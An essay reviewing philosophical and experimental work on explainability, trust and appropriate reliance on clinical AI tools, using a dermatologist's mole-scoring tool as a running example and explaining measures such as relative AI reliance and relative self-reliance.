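Developers often use a second program to explain an opaque tool, but that program may itself be biased or mistaken. If a third program is used to check the second, the same doubt arises about the third, and so on. Durán and Pozzi argue that people must either continue this regress until it becomes useless in practice or accept some explaining program without adequate grounds. They also argue that a person can see how an algorithm reached a result without having reason to believe it. Their example is a network that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from photographs of their faces.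 Knowing which facial features the network used would not explain why anyone commits crimes, or give a judge grounds to accept its classifications.

Experimenters can stop the regress by testing an explanation directly, as in the hiding tests for heatmaps. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) proposes also checking whether different explanation methods give the same explanation in comparable circumstances. Agreement would be reassuring, though similar methods could share a mistake. In both cases, however, testing makes the explanation believable, so anyone who wants to base reliance on explanations needs the kind of evidence that computational reliabilism recommends.

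Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) pose a more serious challenge to reliabilism. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, they argue that when the stakes are high, opacity undermines what a doctor knows about an individual patient. They assume that a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. A doctor may have good evidence that an opaque system is reliable, yet her belief in a particular output could still easily have been false.

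The dermatologist can partly avoid this problem. The tool's test results can support the belief that about 80% of such moles are malignant, and she doesn't have to believe that this one is. But if the camera developed a fault this morning, the 80% no longer applies to today's photographs, and she may be unable to tell. Some faults like this call for better equipment checks, though an odd explanation from the tool might also alert her to one.

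### Accuracy or explanation in medicine

Alex John London argues that medicine should value accuracy above explainability, while Luciano Floridi wants to add explicability to the four traditional principles of biomedical ethics. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus and no trend over time. They describe London and Floridi as figureheads of opposing sides. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, has since argued again against London's side.

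London points out that medicine knows little about the causes of many diseases. Doctors routinely act on associations they cannot explain, and he thinks that rigorous tests have often been a better guide than the theories meant to explain the results. Another author, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, notes that doctors use paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery without fully understanding how they work. London adds that preferring a less accurate tool puts patients at risk. If an opaque tool catches 95 of every 100 melanomas and an explainable one catches 90, a clinic that chooses the explainable one will miss five more in every 100, other things being equal.

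The more accurate tool may not help patients more, because a doctor decides how to use its output. Suppose that, out of 100 melanomas, an explainable tool misses ten and an opaque tool misses five. If the explanations help the doctor catch six of the ten, but she catches none of the five, the clinic finds 96 melanomas with the explainable tool and 95 with the opaque one. These invented figures illustrate an objection in the review that more accurate outputs do not automatically produce healthier patients. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also denies that opaque models are necessarily more accurate than interpretable ones, which are simple enough for a person to follow. If the two are equally accurate, London's argument gives no reason to choose the opaque one.

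Critics also object to the comparison with drugs. Doctors can often expect a drug's effects in a trial to carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a tool may perform much worse in another hospital in the same city. One tool for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists in development, but at a hospital in Thailand the lighting was so poor that the tool could not grade many of the images. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such problems call for better information about how developers trained and tested a tool, not for explanations of its outputs. They are right about the Thai hospital, where the staff needed better lighting and an explanation such as a heatmap would not have helped.

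Some replies to London concern medical knowledge more than the patient in the clinic. Christian Herzog defends explanations partly because they can help practising doctors contribute to medical science. Boge and Mosig, in *Put it to the Test* (2025), argue that the outputs of explanation methods can produce scientific understanding if researchers put them in a testable form and make them part of a proper research process. For example, if heatmaps kept highlighting a pale ring around moles that turned out to be malignant, pathologists could examine the tissue there.

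Oh and Jin, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, warn that even a reliable model with a faithful explanation does not justify a claim about the disease itself. The model and its explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs support from outside the model. This fits with Boge and Mosig's demand for tests. Explanations may therefore help future patients, a benefit that London's argument does not include. But this doesn't show that the dermatologist needs an explanation before she relies on an accurate tool today.

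### Explanation and monitoring

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, try to clarify the common claim that explainability fosters trust. On their definition, it does so if and only if it supports a justified belief that the AI system is trustworthy, and this belief leads the user to monitor the system less. The belief must be due to the system's actual trustworthiness and not, for instance, to an attractive screen. Monitoring covers anything a doctor does to check an output, such as asking a colleague.

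The definition uses three forms of trust from earlier work by Ferrario, Loi and Eleonora Viganò. Simple trust is a readiness to rely on something without monitoring it or having any belief about whether it is trustworthy. A dermatologist has simple trust if she acts on every score because she has no time to think about it. Reflective trust is just the belief that something is trustworthy. She has this if good test results have convinced her but she still checks every score. Someone with paradigmatic trust holds this belief and also relies on the thing without monitoring it. The dermatologist might develop this trust after years of using the tool, once she has learned its pattern of errors and discussed with the engineers how it works.

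Paradigmatic trust can also be unjustified, as when a doctor stops checking a tool because her colleagues praised it. Another doctor might have read excellent test results for the tool but be given no time by her hospital for the checks she would like to make. She does not have the kind of trust that Ferrario and Loi want, because her belief in the tool is not the reason she monitors it little.

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can justify a doctor in monitoring less. Explaining a score doesn't show how often such scores are right, and ordinary tests can measure that without explanations. Ferrario and Loi argue that an explainable tool that has had few tests needs at least as much checking as an opaque one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases. A developer may use explanations to find and correct faults, but it is the corrected version's test results that justify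 relying on it. Above all, a doctor who studies an explanation to decide whether to accept an output is still monitoring the tool.

In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with a tool that is, on average, more accurate than doctors with his experience. A heatmap shows him that the pixels that contributed most to the tool's output are far from the lesion, so he concludes that the tool has probably made a mistake and follows his own judgement. The explanation was useful because it helped him monitor the tool more closely. The example favours explanations, though, because a tool can also be wrong when the heatmap is bright over the lesion, as the chest X-ray tests by Chapagai and colleagues suggest.

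Still, explanations could sometimes reduce monitoring overall by helping users choose which cases to check. Suppose the dermatologist spends five minutes checking each of 100 scores, or 500 minutes. If she could read each explanation in half a minute and use them to pick 20 scores for a full check, she would need only 150 minutes. This would be justified if nearly all the mistakes were among those 20, but she could learn that only from tests on cases with known diagnoses. Ferrario and Loi are therefore right that explanations alone do not justify less monitoring, though explanations tested in this way might.

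They judge explanations more favourably when considering the patient's trust. The patient depends on the doctor and the tool together, which they call an "AI-user dyad". If explanations help the doctor reject wrong outputs, the pair becomes more reliable and the patient has less reason to seek a second opinion. This resolves the apparent paradox that the public can trust medical AI only if it can trust some doctors not to trust the AI fully. Cheon (2025) similarly connects explicability with the warranted trust of people who receive algorithmic decisions and the autonomy of those who make them.

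Patients rarely have figures on how accurate a particular doctor is when using a particular tool. Ferrario and Loi suggest that explainability can serve as a proxy for this information. It is a good proxy only if doctors reject more wrong outputs when they have explanations, which Ferrario and Loi leave for experiments to test.

### What reliance requires

A dermatologist does not need an explanation of a tool's outputs to rely on it if she has the test results and hospital checks that reliance requires. An explanation can still help her notice a strange input or help the developer think of new tests. Explanations matter more when test cases are scarce. If a developer could find only 30 patients on whom to test a tool for a rare disease, the tool's accuracy remains uncertain, and a doctor has good reason to check whether the facts of the case support its diagnosis.

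Many clinicians say explanations matter to them. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. The study treats the gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency. But the two questions measure different things, and clinicians may want an explanation because they have never seen good test results for the tool.

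### What specific trust requires

Specific trust concerns a patient's particular needs, but an explanation may show only which data a program used. Durán and Pozzi describe a report on a 23-year-old man from Vietnam whom a program had classified as having a low income. This was surprising because he had $14,000 in capital gains, and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 fall into that class. According to the report, the result was mainly due to his marital status, relationship and education, not to his ethnicity or country of origin. He could use this information to dispute the result, but it would give him no reason to think anyone had considered his circumstances.

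A medical tool could come closer if it recommended treatment as well as scoring moles. It might then show that the man's blood thinners had raised the threshold for surgery. If this explanation were faithful, he would know that the tool had factored in the drug, but not whether it had given the drug the right weight for him or left out his brother's death. The explanation could help his dermatologist notice that omission and correct for it, which would support his specific trust in her.

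*Justifiability and AI* distinguishes motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. It argues that people should try to make algorithms justifiable and not just explain the algorithms' decisions afterwards. Suppose the clinic decides to wait three months before operating. The blood thinners may be a good justification for waiting even if nobody can explain the tool's score, and that may be enough for reliance.

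But specific trust in a doctor also depends on her motives. The blood thinners would not excuse the dermatologist if her real reason for waiting was a full operating list. The patient could learn from an honest account of her reasons whether she had considered his needs. He could not learn this about the program even from a complete account of its calculations because, according to both Baron and Hatherley, it has no motives.

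### What general trust requires

Someone with general trust in a person or tool can want an explanation, but does not make acceptance depend on getting one. Because general trust involves no vigilance, a need for explanations may seem to show that it has gone. Ferrario and Loi mention a similar thought in Onora O'Neill's Reith Lectures, that tighter institutional control expresses a lack of trust. But when the dying man asks his GP why she has increased his morphine, he may simply be curious, or want to know whether he will be awake when his children come. If she says she will explain in the morning and he takes the dose and sleeps, his trust is intact. If he refuses the dose until she explains, he no longer feels unconditionally safe with her, at least for tonight.

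Explanations may still have helped to create his trust in his GP. For twenty years she may have told him what she was doing and why, and her openness is part of his evidence that she is honest. He can do without an explanation on a particular evening because she has given so many before. If she suddenly refused to explain anything, he would have reason to reconsider his trust.

If an AI assistant gave a user good answers for twenty years and faithfully explained each one, the user would have strong grounds for relying on it in similar matters, but still no assurance that the company providing it would keep it running.

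## How an explanation could calibrate reliance, and how this is measured

Ferrario and Loi left it to experimenters to test whether explanations help doctors reject more wrong outputs. How often doctors follow the tool would be a poor measure of success. If they follow it more often once it comes with explanations, they may have become better at judging its outputs, or they may just be more impressed by it.

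### Persuasion and discrimination

Most users accept right outputs somewhat more often than wrong ones even without an explanation, so an explanation calibrates reliance only if it widens that gap. An explanation that raises acceptance of right and wrong outputs equally persuades users without helping them tell the two apart. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that attempts to calibrate reliance through explanations have mostly failed.

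Explanations can improve decisions without improving calibration. Suppose a tool judges 80 of 100 moles correctly, and its explanations make doctors ten percentage points more likely to accept any output. On average, they will accept eight more right outputs and two more wrong ones, so they will be right six more times, although they are no better at telling a good output from a bad one. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing better decisions with better calibration. They separate how often a user follows a tool from how well she chooses when to follow it. If a tool is right in seven of ten yes-or-no cases and she follows it in seven, she may be right in as few as four cases or in all ten, depending on which seven she picks. If she picks at random, she will be right in 5.8 cases on average, which is worse than following the tool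 every time.

Persuasion can therefore improve decisions only to a limited extent. Schoeffer and colleagues show that users who cannot tell right advice from wrong should not expect to do better than the tool alone. Persuasion can still be worthwhile if doctors are ignoring a very accurate tool, but a hospital could get the same benefit by ordering them to follow it. One of the main reasons for leaving the decision to a doctor is that she may catch some of the tool's mistakes.

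### From the explanation to the decision

Suppose the tool wrongly classifies a benign mole as malignant, and the dermatologist is inclined to agree. For the explanation to prevent the mistake, she has to notice the explanation, compare it with what she knows, detect a flaw and change her decision. Even if she managed each step 80% of the time, she would correct only about 41% of such mistakes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

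The doctor may not notice the explanation because she sees no reason to read it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites a finding that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely. If so, an explanation is least likely to help when the doctor and the tool have made the same mistake. Reading also takes effort, and Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh that effort against what they stand to gain. People are more careful with advice about an email to their boss than with advice about the tone of a tweet.

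People can check an explanation against their own knowledge only if they know something relevant. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and highlighted the words that had most influenced the tool. People do only slightly better than chance at this task, so participants would have had little idea whether a highlighted word was a sign of a fake. A dermatologist knows what an irregular border means, but she may know nothing about a pattern the tool has learned from data. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) briefly reviews earlier work and suggests that being able to verify a claim may matter more than getting an explanation.

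There must also be a flaw for the user to detect. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all of a tool's errors were random, the user would do best to follow it always if it was more accurate than her on average, and never if it was less accurate. Some explanations, such as the heatmaps that only rearrange the classifier's score, also look just as convincing when the output is wrong.

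Users may nevertheless treat such an explanation as evidence. Mishra and colleagues gave people a system's advice about used-car prices and showed some of them the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. The system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right. Participants still followed the advice more often when they could see that the conclusions agreed.

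A user can also miss a flaw in an explanation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. A flawed explanation can also accompany a correct output. If the tool calls a melanoma malignant because of the ink around it, a doctor who sees that reason and rejects the output will leave the melanoma in place. Raees and Papangelis mention an extension of the usual measures that records separately whether the advice and its explanation were correct.

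Finally, she may detect the flaw and follow the tool anyway, because the hospital's rules require it or because she doubts herself. Even rejecting a wrong output may not lead her to the right diagnosis. If the only options are benign and malignant, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but if she rejects one of 50 possible diagnoses for a rash, she still has 49 to choose from.

When the tool is right and the doctor is wrong, the steps are the same, except that she has to detect a flaw in her own judgement. Schemmer and colleagues imagine a child who has seen only big dogs and takes a very small one for a rat. The tool labels the picture "dog" and highlights the part that led to this answer, and the child may then see that the animal has a dog's features despite its size. They suggest that in such cases the user is more the tool's student than its judge. An explanation that helps users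 correct their own mistakes may still be poor at exposing the tool's mistakes, so Schemmer and colleagues measure the two effects separately.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

In their method, the user judges each case alone, sees the tool's advice and then judges the case again. Only cases in which her first judgement differs from the advice count towards the two measures:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the number of cases in which she switches from a wrong judgement to right advice, divided by all cases in which her first judgement was wrong and the advice was right.
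- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the number of cases in which she keeps a right judgement despite wrong advice, divided by all cases in which her first judgement was right and the advice was wrong.

Both measures range from 0 to 1. Despite their names, they measure whether people follow advice, not the attitude of reliance. A perfect user would score 1 on both, though Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will in practice, partly because nobody can recognise random errors.

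Neither RSR nor RAIR means much without the other, because someone who never changes her mind has an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, and someone who always follows the advice has the reverse. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for 223 dermatologists. They kept a correct judgement against wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases, an RSR of 86%. But they also failed to switch to correct advice in 90% of the 1,384 cases where they should have, so the high RSR is not enough to show good judgement.

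### A hundred moles

Suppose a dermatologist judges 100 difficult moles with known biopsy results. She and the tool are both right about 60 of them. Only the tool is right about 20, only she is right about ten, and neither is right about the other ten. Alone, she would be right 70 times and the tool 80 times. If she never changes her answer when the tool agrees with her, the outcome depends on the 30 disagreements:

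| | Switches to right advice (out of 20) | Holds firm against wrong advice (out of 10) | RAIR | RSR | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 79 |
| Persuasive explanation | 16 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 79 |
| Discriminating explanation | 16 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 84 |

Without explanations she is right 79 times (60 + 12 + 7), nine more than she would be alone but one fewer than the tool. With the persuasive explanation she gets four more cases right, but she also gets four wrong that she had right without it. Her accuracy is unchanged, so an experimenter who recorded only that would conclude that the explanation had done nothing. But she now abandons a right answer for the tool's wrong one seven times instead of three. Schemmer and colleagues think that this matters ethically, because the tool leaves a patient worse off when the doctor would have diagnosed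 them correctly without it.

Her ability to tell good advice from bad is the difference between how often she switches to right advice and how often she switches to wrong advice. Without explanations, she switches to 60% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong, a gap of 30 percentage points. The persuasive explanation shrinks the gap to 10 points (80% and 70%), while the discriminating one widens it to 60 (80% and 20%). If there were no gap and she switched in a share *s* of all disagreements, she would be right 70 + 10*s* times on average, so she could match the tool's 80 only by always switching.

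To beat the tool, she has to correct more of its mistakes than she adds. Schemmer and colleagues write this condition as

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

where IA is the number of cases in which only the user is right at first (here ten), and CA is the number in which only the tool is right (here 20). Without explanations, she corrects seven mistakes but wrongly refuses eight right outputs. With the persuasive explanation, the figures are three and four. Only with the discriminating explanation does she come out ahead, with eight corrections and four wrong refusals.

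The condition is harder to meet when the tool is much better than the user. Suppose only the tool were right in 28 cases and only the user were right in two. If she corrected both of the tool's mistakes, she could wrongly reject at most one of its 28 right outputs and still beat it, and if she corrected only one, she could not wrongly reject any. Schoeffer and colleagues add that when a tool is right 90% of the time, a user who follows fewer than 80% of its outputs cannot beat it, however well she chooses which to follow.

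A user may also beat the tool by luck. In Schoeffer and colleagues' example of a tool that is right seven times in ten, someone who follows seven of the ten outputs at random will beat it about 18% of the time. One dermatologist's score of 84 would be weak evidence, and an experimenter would need to test many more doctors or moles. The score also counts all mistakes equally. If the eight wrong outputs she rejected were all false alarms, and the four correct outputs she rejected had all identified melanomas, the clinic might prefer the tool's 80 to her 84.

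Real users sometimes show the persuasive pattern. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with a higher RAIR than feature-based explanations and a lower RSR than no explanation.

### Why the user has to judge first

Suppose the dermatologist had ignored the tool completely, and the experimenter had recorded only her final answers. She would still have agreed with 60 of the tool's 80 right outputs (75%) and ten of its 20 wrong ones (50%). She would seem to be accepting right outputs more often than wrong ones, but only because she was fairly good at diagnosing moles. If the experimenter had also recorded her first judgements, they would have shown that she never changed her mind.

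For the same reason, Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the first judgement and the advice agree. If the doctor says "benign", the tool agrees and she keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she was relying on the tool or on her own judgement.

However, asking for a first judgement changes the task. A person who has already given an answer may cling to it, and she might have thought about the case differently with the tool's answer in front of her. Schemmer and colleagues accept that this may have lowered RAIR in their experiment. Strictly, the two measures describe only people who decide before they see the advice, and many tools are not used that way. The dermatologist comes closer than most users, since she may use the device only on a mole she already finds suspicious, but she has not yet made a diagnosis.

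Schoeffer and colleagues therefore study users who see the case and the advice together. An experimenter can give explanations to a random half of these users and compare the two groups. In the example of the 100 moles, the persuasive explanation would raise acceptance of right outputs from 72 to 76 out of 80, and of wrong ones from 13 to 17 out of 20. The discriminating explanation would also raise acceptance of right outputs to 76, but lower acceptance of wrong ones to 12. Cases where users would have agreed with the tool anyway should be about equally common in both groups, so they would not explain the difference. An experimenter can thus test whether an explanation calibrates reliance without asking users for a first judgement, although calculating RAIR and RSR requires one.

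### What questionnaires measure

Many experimenters also ask users how much they trust the tool. After the last review, Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "The AI can be trusted to provide reliable support" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". This score measures trust in the tool as a whole, so it cannot show whether someone accepted the right outputs and rejected the wrong ones. In their data, participants with higher scores switched to right advice more often but resisted wrong advice less often. Trust scores seem to have tracked a general willingness to accept advice, much like the willingness a persuasive explanation produces.

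Questionnaire scores are a weak guide even to how often people follow advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a correlation of 0.425 between people's answers about relying on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues list time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence among the other influences, and say trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for following advice.

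One remedy is to ask users about each output separately and compare their answers with the tool's performance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, did this with 418 people in the UK, who each saw 15 skin lesions with a tool's scores and heatmaps. For each lesion, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. They barely distinguished between the three, so asking three questions may have produced little more information than asking one. Such ratings can show whether people are more confident in correct outputs, but not whether they rely on them, because a user who doubts an output may still accept it.

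### What the 2026 review found

Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experimental papers from 729 search results. All 22 measured whether people followed advice appropriately, but there was no agreed method for doing so. Ten took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which treats any acceptance of a wrong output as over-reliance. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two took a "dominance" view, which is based on whether a tool's influence over its user helps or harms the decision.

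The choice of view can change the results considerably. In the example of the 100 moles, the dermatologist without explanations agrees with 13 of the tool's 20 wrong outputs. She made the same mistake herself in ten of these cases and gave way to the tool in three. Her over-reliance is 65% on the traditional view, but Schemmer and colleagues would leave out the ten shared mistakes and put it at 30% (three of ten). Her under-reliance is 10% on the traditional view (eight of 80 right outputs) and 40% on theirs (eight of the 20 right outputs where her own first answer was wrong). The names also conflict. Her 12 switches to right advice are "correct AI reliance" for Schemmer and colleagues but "beneficial over-reliance" on the dominance view. A reader who compares over-reliance figures from two papers needs to check which cases each paper counted.

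The papers also reported on over-reliance more often than under-reliance (13 papers compared with eight). The most common measure, used in 16 papers, was the accuracy of the final decisions, which would not have distinguished the persuasive explanation from no explanation. Twenty papers also collected users' impressions, such as trust or confidence, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that these do not necessarily show whether people follow advice appropriately.

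The choice of participants may matter more than the disagreement over measures. Twenty of the 22 papers tested novices, mostly laypeople or online workers, and almost half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Such people often know too little about the task to check an explanation. Explanations that don't help them detect errors might still help an expert such as a dermatologist. About a third of the papers used a simulated AI system, whose mistakes and explanations may not resemble those of a real one.

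Raees and Papangelis add that existing measures suit tasks with one right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting the AI's advice. A language model might draft a treatment plan with the right drug at too high a dose. A doctor who keeps the drug and halves the dose has neither accepted nor rejected the plan, so her decision fits no single category used to calculate RAIR or RSR. Most of the papers also measured single encounters, which show little about how a doctor's behaviour changes over months of using a tool.

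### Specific trust and general trust

None of these measures detects specific or general trust. Even for reliance as an attitude, they provide only indirect evidence, because a user may follow every output just to finish early. In the hotel-review experiment, a wrong answer cost participants a 12-cent bonus, so they had little reason to feel vulnerable.

Specific trust concerns a patient's particular needs, but the biopsy result for each of the 100 moles doesn't depend on whether the patient takes blood thinners. A dermatologist could therefore score 1 on both measures without ever asking about blood thinners. The questionnaire item about "best interests" comes closer to measuring specific trust, but someone could agree with it and still not feel betrayed if the tool failed. To measure specific trust, an experimenter would have to study patients as well as doctors, and find out whether the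 patients would feel wronged, and by whom, if nobody had considered their needs.

General trust is harder still to detect because it covers whatever may come up, while an experiment usually sets one kind of task. A participant may stop checking a tool's outputs out of boredom, which can look like the general trust of the dying man who doesn't check his GP's prescriptions.

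## What experiments with explanations have found

Experiments have not shown that explanations reliably help people tell a tool's right outputs from its wrong ones. Explanations often change how much users say they trust a tool and sometimes change which advice they follow, but these effects vary with the users, the task and when the explanation appears.

### Differences between professionals

An average effect can hide large differences between users. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, had ten sonographers estimate gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from images. They adapted a model that explains its estimates by comparing a new image with typical examples, called prototypes. In a three-stage study, they measured the sonographers' trust, performance and, using a measure they developed, whether reliance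 was appropriate. The paper's theme, according to its subtitle, is how clinicians vary in all three.

Suppose that explanations made six sonographers three days more accurate and four others three days less accurate. The average error would fall by 0.6 days, and a hospital that looked only at the average would buy a feature that made four of its ten sonographers less accurate. But ten participants are too few to show how common each kind of user is, or whether someone who did worse with explanations would do worse again.

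Küper and colleagues looked for the sources of such differences in a much larger group of 223 dermatologists, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The dermatologists rated 24 photographs of skin lesions on a slider from benign to malignant, then saw a simulated tool's rating and could move the slider. The tool rated 19 of the 24 lesions correctly, and the participants knew that it was about 80% accurate. It gave no explanations, so the study shows how experts treat a numerical rating alone.

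The tool's advice had little effect. The dermatologists' accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, although copying the tool every time would have given them 79%. Their RAIR and RSR showed that they seldom changed their minds, and on average they moved the slider only about a tenth of the way towards the tool's rating.

The scoring may exaggerate the dermatologists' reluctance to change their answers, because any answer between 41 and 60 counted as wrong whatever the diagnosis. A dermatologist who rated a melanoma at 30, saw the tool's rating of 83 and moved to 55 had come nearly halfway to the tool's rating, but was still counted as failing to switch.

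Dermatologists who scored a point higher on a five-point scale of propensity to trust technology reported more trust in the tool. Through that trust, they switched to right advice about 2.5 percentage points more often (RAIR) and kept a right answer against wrong advice about 3 points less often (RSR). They were more open to advice but no better at judging it. More experienced dermatologists reported less trust and followed both right and wrong advice less often. They were no more accurate than their juniors before or after seeing the advice.

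These associations are weak and don't establish causation. The dermatologists reported their trust after the task, so following the advice may have raised their trust, rather than the reverse. The paper also says that trust explains 24.1% of the variation in how often people switched to correct advice, but the test statistic reported with that figure implies about 6%. The larger number appears to be the correlation, 0.24, read as a percentage.

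*Adjust for Trust* measured trust after each case instead of only once. Twenty doctors, recruited online, each diagnosed 30 synthetic patients, choosing among four conditions. For each patient, the doctor gave a diagnosis, saw a simulated tool's diagnosis and its confidence, and decided again. The doctor then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the tool from 0 to 10. Doctors working alone were right 74% of the time, and the tool about 71%.

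When doctors had first disagreed with the tool and it was wrong, they accepted its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower. But when the tool was right, doctors who had first disagreed rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Both comparisons rest on small numbers. Twenty doctors with 30 patients each saw fewer than 180 wrong diagnoses between them, and only some of those came when trust was high. The experimenters also did not assign trust at random. A doctor who felt unable to judge a case herself might both rate the tool highly and accept its diagnosis, without her trust being the reason she accepted it.

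### Explanations for doubtful and trusting users

If low trust makes users reject good advice and high trust makes them accept bad advice, the two kinds of user may need different explanations. *Adjust for Trust* tested this idea on doctors, using the same diagnostic task, and on laypeople, using school-level science questions. Each group had 20 doctors or 30 laypeople.

In one experiment, participants whose trust had fallen below 5 saw a short argument for the tool's answer, written by the language model GPT-4o. Compared with participants at similar moments in a group without explanations, they made 13% to 31% fewer unjustified rejections, depending on the task, and their final accuracy was 10% to 19% higher. In another, participants whose trust had risen above 8 saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the tool might be wrong. At those moments, they accepted wrong advice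 10% to 23% less often, and their accuracy was 8% to 20% higher. Participants who received whichever explanation suited their current trust did better overall than those who received only one kind.

Participants who saw a supporting argument with every output had no comparable benefit, and the doctors among them became less accurate. Counter-explanations helped less when they appeared every time, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

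The content of the explanations may not account for all of the effect. The supporting arguments came with a compulsory 15-second wait, and in a further experiment with laypeople, a ten-second pause without an explanation reduced the acceptance of wrong advice when trust was high. Pausing to display "The AI is thinking..." when trust was low had no effect, and the message was untrue, since the tool did no extra reasoning. The comparisons also have a statistical problem, because an explanation given early in the session could change who reported low trust later. The low-trust moments in the two groups may therefore have involved different sorts of people.

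The result carried over from the simulated tool to a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards. Among laypeople with very low or very high trust, adapting the explanations raised accuracy on the science questions from 58.4% to 67.8%. At high trust, it also reduced the share they accepted of the wrong answers they had first disagreed with, from 56.4% to 42.4%. The experimenters could not find enough doctors to repeat this test with diagnoses.

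The method would be hard to use in a clinic. It depended on users reporting their trust after every case, and several attempts to infer trust from session records instead were poor at detecting very low or very high trust. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas dermatologists often do not, so their trust may drift with nothing to correct it. *Adjust for Trust* also acknowledges the ethical risk that a system that chooses its arguments according to users' state of mind could manipulate them as easily as help them, and recommends telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

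### Judging before or after the advice

A simpler proposal is to make users give their own answer before they see the advice. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested this together with explanations on 298 people recruited online. The participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw the grades, family background and tuition debts of 15 real students, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated tool predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly. Half of the participants saw its prediction at once, and the other half had to answer first. In each group, about half also saw an explanation that listed the three facts most in line with the prediction.

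The explanations had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with the tool or accepted its wrong predictions. Making a judgment before seeing the tool's prediction raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by a factor of about 1.6. For example, if 40% of people would accept a particular wrong prediction when shown it immediately, about 51% would accept it after judging first.

Spillner and colleagues cite two earlier studies with the opposite result. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and others, judging first reduced over-reliance, and in another study, veterinary radiologists who judged first agreed with an AI system less often. Spillner and colleagues suggest that their own participants were more open to a second opinion because they had already spent time on a case. Another possibility is that some participants made the same mistake as the tool and felt confirmed when it agreed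 with them. Their experiment used the traditional measure of over-reliance, which includes such shared mistakes. All participants also saw the same four wrong predictions, so a different four might have produced a different result.

These conflicting results matter to experimenters as well as designers. Measuring RAIR and RSR requires asking people for a first judgement, and it is unclear whether doing so makes them more or less likely to accept wrong advice.

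Explanations did affect reported trust, but only in combination with the order of events. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Judged first | Saw the advice at once |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 3.34 | 3.09 |
| Without explanations | 3.20 | 3.25 |

Explanations were associated with higher trust among people who had already judged the case and lower trust among people who had not. Someone who has already noticed a student's failed exams may be pleased to see the tool list them too, but the list can't confirm anything for someone who has not yet formed a view. The differences were small, and the statistical model accounted for only 8% of the variation in trust. Even so, an experiment in which everyone judged the case first would have led to the opposite conclusion from one in which nobody did.

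The experiment's main weakness is its explanations. The program chose the three facts that best fitted each prediction, so even a wrong prediction came with three supporting facts. Participants could notice that the facts were weak, but the facts could not reveal a fault in the tool's reasoning, because the simulated tool did no reasoning. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the order of judgement than about explanations in general. Participants also received the same payment however well they judged, and no student's future depended on their judgements.

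### How closely reported trust and behaviour go together

People who say they trust a tool more follow it somewhat more. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 both with how often participants agreed with the tool and with how often they changed their minds after it disagreed with them. A correlation of that size accounts for about 6% of the variation in behaviour, close to the 5.8% that Küper and colleagues found among dermatologists. Participants who felt they knew the university system well reported more trust than the others but did not agree with the tool more often.

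*Adjust for Trust* reports far higher correlations, between 0.80 and 0.95, for trust and the rate of switching to the tool's answer. The main reason is probably that the experimenters pooled all the decisions made at each level of trust and correlated the share of switches at each level with trust. If people switched 30% of the time when trust was low and 60% of the time when it was high, and both states were equally common, the pooled correlation would be 1, but the correlation between trust and individual decisions would be only 0.30. The pooled results show that trust and switching rise together on average, but they don't show that anyone could predict a particular doctor's next decision.

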